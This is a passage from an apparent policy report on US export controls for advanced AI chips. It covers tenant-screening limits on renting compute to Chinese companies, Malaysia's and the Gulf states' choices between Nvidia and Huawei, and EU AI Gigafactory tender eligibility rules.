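|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 15% |
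| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 11% |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 7% |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 4% |

Before the servers leave the factory, the builder will ask the ministry how it screens its tenants. A ministry that treats its list of users as confidential may have to disclose it or lose the order. The ministry will need to ask each tenant where its headquarters are, who its ultimate parent is, who else can control its decisions, whether it resells capacity and for whom it is training models. The question about control goes further than the headquarters test. A Portuguese company in which a Chinese investor holds 30% has no Chinese parent in the ordinary sense, but the ministry should investigate if that investor can block major decisions.

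Say the ministry starts with four tenants. A Portuguese bank rents 200 chips, which do not count. The local subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker rents 400, which is 6.3 million TPP. A Lisbon software firm rents 300 to train a model for a Chinese phone maker, so its 4.7 million TPP counts too, even though the firm is Portuguese. A Portuguese start-up rents the last 100. The total for Chinese companies is 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP, and the ministry needs no licence. This assumes that BIS adds all such tenants together. WilmerHale's description of the calculation suggests that it does, and a cautious operator would add them together too.

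A year later a Chinese group buys the start-up. The start-up keeps its 100 chips and its staff, but the ministry is now giving Chinese companies access to 800 chips, or 12.7 million TPP. The same would happen if the start-up left and a Chinese-owned firm took its place. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. The owner, the operator or anyone else who makes the change must get the licence, even if they had no part in importing the hardware. The ministry would have to apply to BIS for a licence or cut the Chinese tenants back to 757 chips.

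If it did neither, General Prohibition 10 could apply. A maintenance company that knew of the violation could not safely keep servicing the chips, so the universities' share of the machine would suffer too.

Because TPP measures speed rather than total work, a Chinese company that used 800 H100s for one weekend would appear to cross the limit, while one that used 700 all year would stay below it despite doing more than a hundred times as much work. An operator that sells short bursts of capacity therefore has to limit peak use as well as average use, probably through the software that assigns jobs to chips.

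The rule is harder to apply to university research. A Chinese doctoral student at a Portuguese university is not a company headquartered in China, and her presence does not make the university's work Chinese. It is less clear whether the rule covers a joint project with a university in Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "companies" in its summary of the rule, but to an "entity" in its explanation of the new control, which could include a university. Few such projects would use 758 chips at once, but the ministry would have to add their chips to the total for its commercial rentals.

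Much of this has to go into the rental contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts may not give operators the information or protection they need. The ministry would want each tenant to disclose its owners and end customers, report any change in advance and accept suspension if the total would otherwise cross the limit. Without a suspension clause, the ministry could be bound by contract to provide capacity that American law forbids it to provide.

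### Licences before delivery

A buyer in Malaysia faces a difficulty before any tenant arrives, because the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips and servers going there. The rule also covers Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees too high a risk that hardware sent to these five countries will end up in China, and it can add more countries.

BIS considers American security and foreign policy in each application, along with how well the buyer's country enforces its own export controls and how closely it cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to a second briefing in the National Law Review (2026). A ministry's chances therefore depend partly on its country's customs service and trade law. BIS has not promised to approve orders that meet a published standard, so buyers will find it hard to fix a delivery date in a tender.

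An exemption favours American cloud companies. The supplier needs no destination licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided the supplier reports the chips, the parties and the destination to BIS each month. Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian ministry would need for the same servers. A government in one of the five countries may get capacity sooner by renting from an American company, but it would own none of the machines and have less say over who may use them. WilmerHale note that the 12 million TPP limit still applies to data centres run by American companies.

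The United Arab Emirates is under a separate regime. Holland & Knight report that chips going there need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain pre-approved entities. An approved data-centre company would therefore seem to lose the exemption for any purchase that includes an unapproved partner. The arrangement is part of a wider bargain between Washington and the Gulf states.

In most of Europe, and in Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, the destination does not trigger a licence requirement for an ordinary buyer. Katten call this good news for data centres in allied countries, which can still buy American chips. The headquarters test and the limit on rentals to Chinese companies still apply to them, and they must answer suppliers' questions. BIS can also use "is informed" letters to require licences for particular items, customers or destinations.

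The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens governments in the preamble. It plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and lists possible responses, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower rank in its country groups. Import restrictions would go well beyond export control because they could affect a country's trade in goods unrelated to computing. The Portuguese government, for example, therefore has some reason to care how a private data centre in Porto screens its tenants.

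### Chips designed at home

A government that buys chips from a domestic designer to avoid some of these conditions may still depend on an American licence, because the foundry that makes the chips now needs one unless the designer is approved or authorized. That status is easier to get in some countries than in others.

Chip designers headquartered in Taiwan or in BIS's country groups A:1 and A:5, which include Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, can qualify as authorized. Israeli designers cannot, although Israel is a close American partner with a large chip-design industry. The law firm Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers without individual approval.

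According to the second National Law Review briefing, foundries must check a designer's location separately from its parent's headquarters. A Singaporean start-up with a Japanese parent, for example, could face the stricter treatment because of its own address. Authorized designers in favoured countries need to apply for full approval by 31 December 2026 if they want to keep their easier access to foundries. In an April rule, BIS (2026) extended this deadline from 13 April.

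### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally repealed a more ambitious scheme that BIS never enforced. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for countries according to how far Washington trusted them.

- The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 close allies and partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could obtain chips in large numbers if they met certain conditions.
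- Most other countries were in the second tier. BIS planned to allow each of them about 790 million TPP in total up to the end of 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, though data-centre companies could apply for a special status that gave them more. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, did not count towards the national total.
- China and the other D:5 countries, with Macau, made up the third tier, which remained closed in practice.

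Portugal was in the second tier, along with Poland, Switzerland and Israel. Its 5,000-chip cluster would have been three times the small-order allowance and would have used up a tenth of the national allocation. Under the November rule, the same purchase needs no destination licence and there is no national ceiling. WilmerHale call the new threshold of 12 million TPP low and point out that the old small-order allowance was more than twice as high. But the old allowance limited what a customer could import, while the new threshold limits what Chinese companies can rent from that customer, so the November rule is much less restrictive for a Portuguese ministry that rents nothing to Chinese companies.

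The Diffusion Rule also introduced a control on the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, of the most powerful closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. That April, SIA (2025), the American chip makers' trade association, submitted 11 pages of objections, describing parts of the rule as complex and impractical. American allies also protested, according to Morrison Foerster. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies were unsure which provisions still applied. The repeal removed the tiers, the national allocations and the control on model weights.

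### Can BIS regulate a rental?

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. A data centre that rents out computing time does not send its customer any of these, and BIS used to advise that such a service was outside the EAR. WilmerHale add that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access through cloud services. By asking for this power, BIS seems to concede that it lacks it. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale consider it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

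BIS has a reasonable defence for new sales. The licence attaches to the chip, and American export controls have long depended on how the recipient will use the goods. A supplier may need a licence for an ordinary pump if it knows the pump is going to a missile programme. Refusing to export a chip because a Chinese company will use it remotely is a similar control. BIS can also argue that its powers cover a later change of tenant, since the Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. It is more doubtful that a new tenant on an unchanged server amounts to a new end use, but the argument has some basis in the statute's wording.

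The 90-day provision has a weaker legal basis. An operator that has served the same Chinese tenant since 2024 has neither exported anything nor changed the use of its chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the operator would break by continuing to serve the tenant without a licence. BIS says only that such operators may "face future export restrictions". That sounds more like a threat to block future chip supplies than a penalty for using existing chips, but it may be just as effective against a company that plans to expand.

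BIS has provoked a sharper dispute by claiming that much of this trade was already illegal. The headquarters test, in force since November 2023, applies to advanced hardware "for an entity" based in China or another D:5 country. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS argues that the test always covered more than deliveries to Chinese companies. By its interpretation, exporters also needed a licence if a Chinese company was the buyer behind the transaction, or was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the control under this interpretation to report themselves.

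The two controls can apply to different data centres. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 of Portugal's 5,000 H100s has only 20% of the chips, but its 15.8 million TPP exceeds the new threshold. If it rents 60 of the 100 H100s in a small commercial centre, it has less than 1 million TPP but is the primary user, so BIS would apply the older control. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) raises a further doubt about "bare-metal" rentals, in which a customer has a whole physical server to itself. If BIS looked at each server separately, a Chinese customer could be the exclusive user of a server however large the data centre was.

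Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past projects contestable, and National Law Review treats them as retroactive. BIS's reading of the word "for" is possible, since one can install a server for a tenant as well as for an owner. But the passage that Holland & Knight quote from the older control contains no 50% test, and BIS's own advice on cloud services supported the opposite reading. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes Chinese companies as having been able to rent this capacity abroad before November. A company accused over a contract signed in 2024 could reasonably argue that BIS had given it no fair warning, but that argument would be much weaker for a contract signed today.

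That argument may take years to reach a court. BIS has five years to bring a penalty case, so it has until late 2028 to challenge exports made in late 2023. An operator that reports itself may receive a lower penalty but gives BIS the evidence. Staying silent risks a heavier penalty if BIS's reading prevails. A licence obtained under the 90-day provision would allow the service to continue but would not necessarily excuse earlier conduct.

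### Data-centre plans in South-East Asia

Both disputes matter most in South-East Asia, where Chinese customers helped to pay for the recent growth in data centres. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. It attributes much of the rise to data centres built to rent computing power to Chinese companies, and says smuggling probably accounts for some of it.

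A locally owned operator in Malaysia with a large Chinese tenant now needs one licence to keep the tenant after 17 February 2027 and another to import more chips. An American competitor there with a similar tenant needs only the licence for the tenant. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to assess possible service interruptions and lost revenue now, and Katten lists data-centre financiers among the businesses affected. A lender that approved a project because of a long lease to a Chinese tenant has to consider whether BIS will let the tenant stay. If the locally owned operator replaced the tenant with a local or Western customer, it would no longer need a licence for remote access, but it would still need one for new hardware.

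American operators could lose their advantage. President Trump recently spoke of possible restrictions on data centres that American companies run abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, but it is unclear whether his remarks will lead to a policy.

Governments in the region can improve their companies' chances by tightening their own supervision, which BIS weighs in licensing decisions. Malaysia had begun doing so around the time of the rule. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same article relays a TechCrunch report that US officials had wanted to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, through an entity list. The report is unconfirmed and nobody has proved wrongdoing by the company,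 but it may well lead banks and chip suppliers to question similar operators more closely.

It is too early to count delayed or cancelled projects. The first firm evidence should come in February, when operators with large Chinese tenants must have a licence, give up part of the business or risk enforcement by BIS. How much computing power Chinese AI laboratories lose will also depend on what those operators decide.

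## How did Malaysia and the Gulf states choose between American and Chinese suppliers?

In May 2025 the Malaysian government disowned a private project built on Huawei's Ascend chips, two days after a deputy minister had launched it. By September 2026 it was considering Huawei's chips again, for a much larger state project. The Emirati company G42 began removing its Chinese equipment in 2023 and has since received American chips on explicit conditions. Humain, a Saudi state company founded in 2025, chose American chips from the start. American pressure changed what G42 bought and kept, but in Malaysia the only demonstrated effect so far has been on what officials were willing to announce.

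### Three days in May 2025

The Malaysian project attracted little attention at first. In April 2025 Huawei's Malaysian subsidiary and Skyvast, a local technology company, signed a memorandum on a "sovereign AI cloud" (one under Malaysian control) that would run on Ascend chips. News Hub Asia's *Huawei Malaysia forms AI collaborations with local players* reports that the digital minister attended the exchange of documents. His ministry then announced the memorandum and named the Ascend chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia’s MITI says govt not involved in AI project*.

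On 19 May, six days after BIS had warned buyers worldwide about Ascend chips, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching launched the system in Kuala Lumpur. It offered a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, on Huawei hardware. She gave an assurance that the data would stay in Malaysia under Malaysian management, according to *Malaysia Launches Region’s First Sovereign Full-Stack AI Infrastructure* (2025) by Bernama, the state news agency. She also called the system "a strategic national asset" and warned that Malaysians might otherwise remain "perpetual consumers of technologies defined by others", according to Newswav's *Malaysia launches strategic AI infrastructure with global ambition*.

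On Tuesday 20 May David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X that "the full Chinese stack is here". He cited the launch as a reason for dropping the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped Malaysia's purchases of American chips. Teo's office withdrew her remarks on Huawei without explanation when Bloomberg asked about the speech, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*.

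On 21 May the trade ministry said that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project. The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* reports that the ministry promised full compliance with export control laws and with "emerging guidance from global regulatory authorities". The ministry also reaffirmed Malaysia's sovereign right to make its own policy and did not rule out buying from Huawei. Huawei told Lim (2025) that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none (*The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*).

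Developing Telecoms places the withdrawal shortly after Sacks's post, but Malaysia had other reasons to avoid a dispute with the United States. According to the news site Domino Theory, it had been negotiating with Washington over tariffs and chip controls since 6 May and sent a delegation there the week after the launch. The United States had threatened a 24% tariff on Malaysian goods, temporarily lowered to 10%, and was considering a separate tariff on chips, of which Malaysia had sold it $16.2 billion worth in 2024. American officials were also drafting new chip controls for countries suspected of passing Nvidia hardware to China, including Malaysia. These threats may have mattered more to the Malaysian government than the guidance on Ascend chips.

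### Eight chips and a plan for 3,000

The only hardware reported at the launch was one server with eight Ascend chips. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia launches sovereign AI stack with DeepSeek and Huawei GPUs* identifies the server as an AlterMatic DT250. The figure of 3,000 was a target for 2026, which Bloomberg took from Teo's prepared remarks about 3,000 "units of Huawei's primary AI offering". If a unit were a server with eight chips, the plan would have been for 24,000 chips, but Skyvast and its Chinese partner Leadyo spoke of 3,000 GPUs, a common name for accelerators.

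The budget supports the lower figure of 3,000 chips. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* reports that $60 million was for deploying the chips. That works out to $20,000 each for 3,000 chips but $2,500 each for 24,000, which is implausibly cheap for a data-centre accelerator. The plan was therefore almost certainly for 3,000 chips, or 375 servers of the kind shown at the launch. CRN Asia's yearly targets also end at 3,000, although they are muddled because an article from 2025 gives 500 units for "this year" and 2,000 "in 2025".

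Huawei's denial is compatible with the server at the launch, because Huawei denied only that it had itself sold the chips in Malaysia, and another company could have supplied them. The trade ministry's description of the project as private seems accurate about its ownership, but the state was involved. CRN Asia reported that Skyvast planned to divide the capacity equally between public and private users, and that the early users included the Prime Minister's Office and a public university, Universiti Teknologi Malaysia.

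Even the full plan was modest. If all 3,000 chips had been Ascend 910Cs, their total processing performance would have been about 36 million, roughly that of 2,300 Nvidia H100s. Domino Theory compares the project with Oracle's plan for a Malaysian cluster of up to 131,000 Nvidia chips.

There is no public evidence that the 3,000 chips arrived, and no announcement that Skyvast cancelled the order. BIS's guidance may have deterred lenders or suppliers, but nobody has documented this. The government withdrew only its endorsement, since it had made no purchase that it could cancel.

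### Malaysia considers Huawei again

In its 2026 budget, the government announced a larger project of its own, a sovereign AI cloud costing RM2 billion (about $490 million) to hold classified information and personal data. It chose the state-owned operator Telekom Malaysia by public tender to run the main infrastructure, according to *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push* (Kannan, 2026). Telekom Malaysia already uses Huawei equipment in its cloud network and Nvidia chips in its AI computing service.

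In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Malaysian government was leaning towards the Ascend 910C, one of the chips named in BIS's guidance. Its unnamed sources did not know how many chips Malaysia would buy, and one said the government regarded the decision as purely commercial. According to the report, which The Business Times carried as *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones.

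Kannan also attributes Malaysia's interest to Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's concern about the US Cloud Act, under which American courts can order American technology companies to hand over data they store abroad. The Act is a much stronger reason to avoid American cloud companies than to avoid American chips, since it applies to companies that hold data and Telekom Malaysia could run Nvidia servers itself. The government seems to have kept open the option of buying American chips. Kannan reports that it was considering a second tender in which Nvidia and AMD could compete, and that officials from its National Security Council planned to discuss the project in Washington later that month.

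On 18 November the American and Malaysian governments announced that they would cooperate on Malaysia's sovereign AI cloud, with $50 million in American support, about a tenth of the budget. The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* reports that Malaysia will decide how the cloud is designed, procured and operated, and that American companies may take part under Malaysian procurement rules. The announcement named no chip supplier and did not exclude Huawei.

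Washington made its offer two days after releasing the November rule, under which a supplier would need a licence to send Nvidia chips to Telekom Malaysia. An American cloud company could import them without a licence, but using such a company would revive Anwar's concern about the Cloud Act. BIS could solve this by promising Telekom Malaysia a licence, but neither government has announced one. Until Malaysia signs a contract, it is impossible to tell whether American pressure has changed its choice of chip.

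### What Malaysia now enforces

Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a government permit to send American AI chips out of the country, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* explains. But it requires no licence to import the chips and does not make data centres disclose who uses them. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Until November 2026 the main limit on this business came from Nvidia, which requires its cloud partners to identify customers and keep Chinese business below half of their services.

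The Malaysian government acted after BIS added seven companies in South-East Asia to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing the risk that they would divert chips. The seven include Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. The Rakyat Post's *Anwar* (2026) reports that the trade ministry told all 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the American rules and advised them not to host the listed companies. The ministry also began drafting a law that would require data centres to disclose their operators, electricity use and chip imports. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg on 25 November that "we will comply".

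A week later the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that "we do not even know who is importing these chips". According to Hindustan Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, he had asked Washington for a list of the importers so that customs officials could check whether the equipment was later shipped elsewhere. His admission casts doubt on the 2025 permit system, because officials with no record of a server's arrival will struggle to notice if it leaves without a permit.

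| Malaysian measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit to send American AI chips out of the country | July 2025 | In force |
| Cooperation with Washington on the sovereign cloud | 18 November 2026 | Announced; contracts with American companies still to come |
| Notice to 117 projects to follow American rules | November 2026 | Issued |
| Advice not to host companies on the Entity List | November 2026 | Issued as advice |
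| Law on disclosing operators, electricity use and chip imports | November 2026 | In drafting |
| Record of chip importers | 1 December 2026 | Waiting for information from Washington |

In a trade agreement that Trump and Anwar signed in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, Malaysia made a broader promise to cooperate with American export controls on sensitive technology and to keep Malaysian companies from undermining them. The agreement did not take effect on signature and its present status is unclear, so the promise may not be legally binding. The permit system predates the agreement in any case.

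Malaysia has strong economic reasons to cooperate. Data-centre and cloud projects accounted for RM123.5 billion of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the total. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the American restrictions could reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That case assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and that a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed.

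But Anwar has not agreed to exclude Chinese companies. In an interview that The Rakyat Post summarised, he said Malaysia would enforce the conditions on American chips but would not block Chinese data centres. The two promises are formally compatible, but a Chinese-owned data centre in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre boom, cannot freely import Nvidia's best chips. It would have to do work that needs no advanced accelerators, obtain an American licence or install Chinese chips. Malaysia's compliance with American rules could therefore create some demand for Huawei's products.

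### G42 gives up its Chinese equipment

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by the Emirati national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese technology companies. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to the Emirates, which gave Washington a direct way to influence G42's plans. That December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42's investment fund sold its Chinese holdings soon afterwards.

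In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on competition with China added to the pressure by asking the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42 itself. He alleged that the company had links to China's military, which G42 denied. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. These were not published in full, but the New York Times reported that they included removing Chinese equipment from G42's operations.

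In this case, American rules influenced an actual choice. Giving up the Chinese equipment it already had cost G42 money, and Peng explained the decision as a choice between the two countries. But G42 was not mainly choosing between Nvidia's and Huawei's accelerators. It was already buying American AI hardware, including supercomputers from the Californian company Cerebras, and few of Huawei's Ascend chips had left China. The American conditions mostly affected G42's other equipment and its investments.

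G42 has said it complied with its commitment to remove the equipment, and the American government was satisfied enough to approve later exports. However, no independent audit appears to be public, so it is hard to establish how thorough the removal was. The commitment also covers only G42, and Emirati telecoms operators have continued to use Huawei equipment in their mobile networks.

### From 500,000 chips a year to a list of approved buyers

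During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the Emirates agreed to build an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary arrangement that would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. The Emirates promised to guard against diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. A Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today said the Emirati and Saudi deals together covered tens of thousands of chips, and "likely upwards of a million", but that shipments would still need licences.

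American companies received licences first. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had permission to ship newer chips equivalent to 60,400 Nvidia A100s to the Emirates. Later that month the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 and Humain of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which press reports generally took to mean 35,000 for each company. For G42 this was about a third of its annual share under the reported plan. If each GB300 counts as one B300, with a TPP of about 54,000, then 35,000 of them equal roughly 119,000 H100s, or more than 50 times the computing power of Skyvast's entire plan.

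The department made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements. According to AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 said it would run the chips under its "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of compliance rules that it had designed and the department had approved. G42 therefore makes the daily checks itself. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the Emirates, who works with local authorities to detect diversion.

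In July 2026 BIS replaced case-by-case licensing for some buyers with a list of exempt recipients. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), allows Emirati government agencies, G42, G42's cloud subsidiary Core42 and certain American companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, names Amazon, Apple and xAI among the American companies. The exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user are on the list. It does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors unless BIS has approved them separately, so an Emirati ministry that wanted a state-owned company to own and run its computers might still need a licence.

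The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the eased controls by citing the UAE's status as a defence partner and its support for American interests, including in a recent military operation. The rule also includes a promise to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify. The report does not show that the payment influenced the rule, but the connection makes it harder for other governments to see the favourable treatment as a reward for good security alone.

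G42 had to give up Chinese suppliers to get American chips, and its approval for the easiest access to them is temporary. Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* (2026) notes that G42 and Core42 have 270 days to become "U.S. companies"; otherwise, they must apply to remain approved. According to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile, the period ends on 6 April 2027, when their authorisation expires automatically unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its introduction to the rule, BIS does not explain whether a company counts as American because of where it is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or who owns it.

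The November 2026 rule kept the exemption for approved buyers, according to Holland & Knight. The new limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies should also apply to G42, because BIS stated in July that being on the approved list does not override its end-use controls. G42 could therefore import 35,000 chips without a licence but need one to rent a small fraction of them to Chinese companies.

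### Humain and Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain. The crown prince launched the company in May 2025, a day before Trump arrived in Riyadh. During the visit, Nvidia announced that it would supply 18,000 GB300s for Humain's first phase and several hundred thousand chips over five years. AMD agreed to provide accelerators for up to 500 megawatts of data centres. As with G42, the announcements came before the licences, and that November the United States approved far fewer chips than the companies had discussed.

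Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said that the company will not buy Huawei equipment. This was easier for Humain than for G42 because Humain was a new company with no Chinese hardware to remove. It is also weaker evidence than G42's case that American rules changed a company's decision, since Humain planned to use American accelerators from the beginning. The pledge still gives Washington grounds to withhold chips if Humain breaks it, and it rules out Huawei as a second supplier if American approvals are slow.

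BIS treats Saudi Arabia more strictly than the Emirates. Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, from which BIS removed the Emirates in July, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule restored the licence requirement for that group. Humain's suppliers therefore need permission for chips beyond those already approved. BIS can reconsider Humain's security each time they apply, whereas a listed buyer in Abu Dhabi undergoes its main review when it seeks approval.

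Saudi Arabia has kept its Chinese suppliers. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and Alibaba runs another through a joint venture with Saudi partners. So a Saudi ministry can use a Chinese cloud for ordinary services while Humain builds its AI data centres with Nvidia and AMD.

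## How do allied governments keep Chinese suppliers out of their own tenders?

American allies' procurement rules mostly deal with companies: who may bid, who controls the bidder and who will run the machine. They rarely ban Chinese AI chips by name. The European Union's tender for AI Gigafactories appears to contain no clause against Huawei's chips, but a bid that relied on them would have little chance of winning. The United States is stricter in its own purchasing. From December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronics containing chips from three Chinese manufacturers.

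### What a rule can exclude

Governments have five main tools, and a supplier that one of them excludes may pass another.

| Tool | What the buyer checks | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership test | Where a bidder is established, or who controls it | India's Rule 144(xi) | Chinese chips in a local company's servers |
| Component ban | Who made the parts | Section 5949 in the United States | A Chinese company selling American chips |
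| Official designation | Whether an authority has named the supplier as a risk | The EU's planned rules on high-risk suppliers | Companies that nobody has named yet |
| Funding condition | How a subsidised operator spends public money | Section 889 in the United States, for grants and loans | Equipment bought with private money |
| Technical specification | Speed, software and delivery | Minimum performance in the Gigafactories tender | Any Chinese chip that is good enough |

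A technical specification is the easiest of these measures to defend because it does not mention nationality, but it is the least reliable for security because a better Chinese chip would meet it.

### Who may bid for an AI Gigafactory

Each gigafactory is to be a data centre with at least the computing power of 75,000 Nvidia H100s. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and its partner states buy supercomputers, published the tender on 30 July 2026. The tender covers four medium-sized projects (Lot 1) and three large ones (Lot 2). Private consortia will own the machines, and the public authorities will buy computing time on them. The EU will pay at most 17% of the cost of each project's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match its contribution.

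The legal basis is Regulation (EU) 2026/150 of January 2026. Its Article 12b(3), which EuroHPC JU quotes in its answers about the programme, requires the tender to restrict or exclude companies from outside the participating states where their involvement would harm the Union's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". Companies from countries that have signed a cooperation agreement with the EU are exempt in principle. The member states had pushed for strict wording. A note accompanying the Council of the EU's November draft, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), lists stronger safeguards against outside companies among the main changes to the Commission's proposal. The article governs who may join a consortium but does not mention where the consortium's chips come from.

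The specifications of EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) require every consortium member and named subcontractor to be established in one of 64 listed countries and territories. The list includes the United States, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not China or Taiwan. Because TSMC is based in Taiwan, hardly anyone could bid if the list applied to the origin of chips.

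The requirement to come from a listed country does not apply to chips because the specifications generally treat suppliers differently from subcontractors. A company that only sells hardware to the consortium is exempt unless its business falls within the subject of the tender. Selling accelerators probably does not, since the authorities are buying computing services. A chip maker that also ran the cluster's cloud software would be more likely to count as a subcontractor.

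The test is stricter for the coordinator, the company that leads the project. Companies established in the EU and citizens of member states must control it, and EuroHPC JU's definition of control includes majority ownership, veto rights, and financial or commercial links. The company that hosts the machine must be established in a member state. Other consortium members need only pass the establishment test. On paper, the German subsidiary of a Chinese company could therefore join a consortium that its parent in Shenzhen could not, although American export law would treat both as Chinese.

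Other clauses restrict who can run the machine. The host's or coordinator's own staff must carry out critical operations inside the EU, and the consortium may not subcontract core technical work to companies established outside the EU. Operating data must stay outside the jurisdiction of countries not on the list. These rules would prevent a Chinese vendor from administering the system from China, and could make an ordinary remote-maintenance contract difficult. They have much less effect on a vendor that only supplies chips.

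The consortium must also screen everyone who uses the machine, including the customers of any American cloud company that rents part of it. A public oversight body must approve access for foreign companies that raise security concerns. These checks should help consortia buy American chips, because suppliers now need to know whether Chinese companies will have more than about 758 H100s' worth of computing power, which is only 3% of the smallest permitted first phase.

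### Could a bidder propose Huawei's chips?

The tender measures the size of each project in "H100-equivalents", the number of chips multiplied by the chip model's index score. EuroHPC JU publishes scores for eleven products, all from Nvidia, AMD or Google. A bidder may propose another chip if it calculates the score from the vendor's official data, so Huawei's absence from the list does not exclude it.

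The score combines a chip's arithmetic speed with the speed of its memory. For each number format, the formula is:

P = 1 ÷ (1/M + 1/C)

C is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions. M is the number its memory could support under the tender's assumptions. If either is low, P is low too. The tender then adds up P for seven number formats, using fixed weights, and divides the result by the H100's total of 501.

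Huawei engineers have published most of the figures needed to estimate a score for the Ascend 910C. At 16 bits it performs 752 trillion operations per second, and its memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second gives an M of 800, so P is about 388. With 8-bit whole numbers, C is 1,504 and M is 1,600, so P is about 775. The 16-bit formats have a combined weight of 0.35 and the 8-bit whole-number format has 0.1875:

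(388 × 0.35) + (775 × 0.1875) ≈ 281

Dividing 281 by 501 gives a score of about 0.56. The score omits 32-bit arithmetic, which has a weight of only 0.05, and counts as zero both 4-bit formats and 8-bit floating point, which the 910C is not known to support in hardware. If the evaluators accepted a software substitute for 8-bit floating point at full speed, the score would rise to about 0.85.

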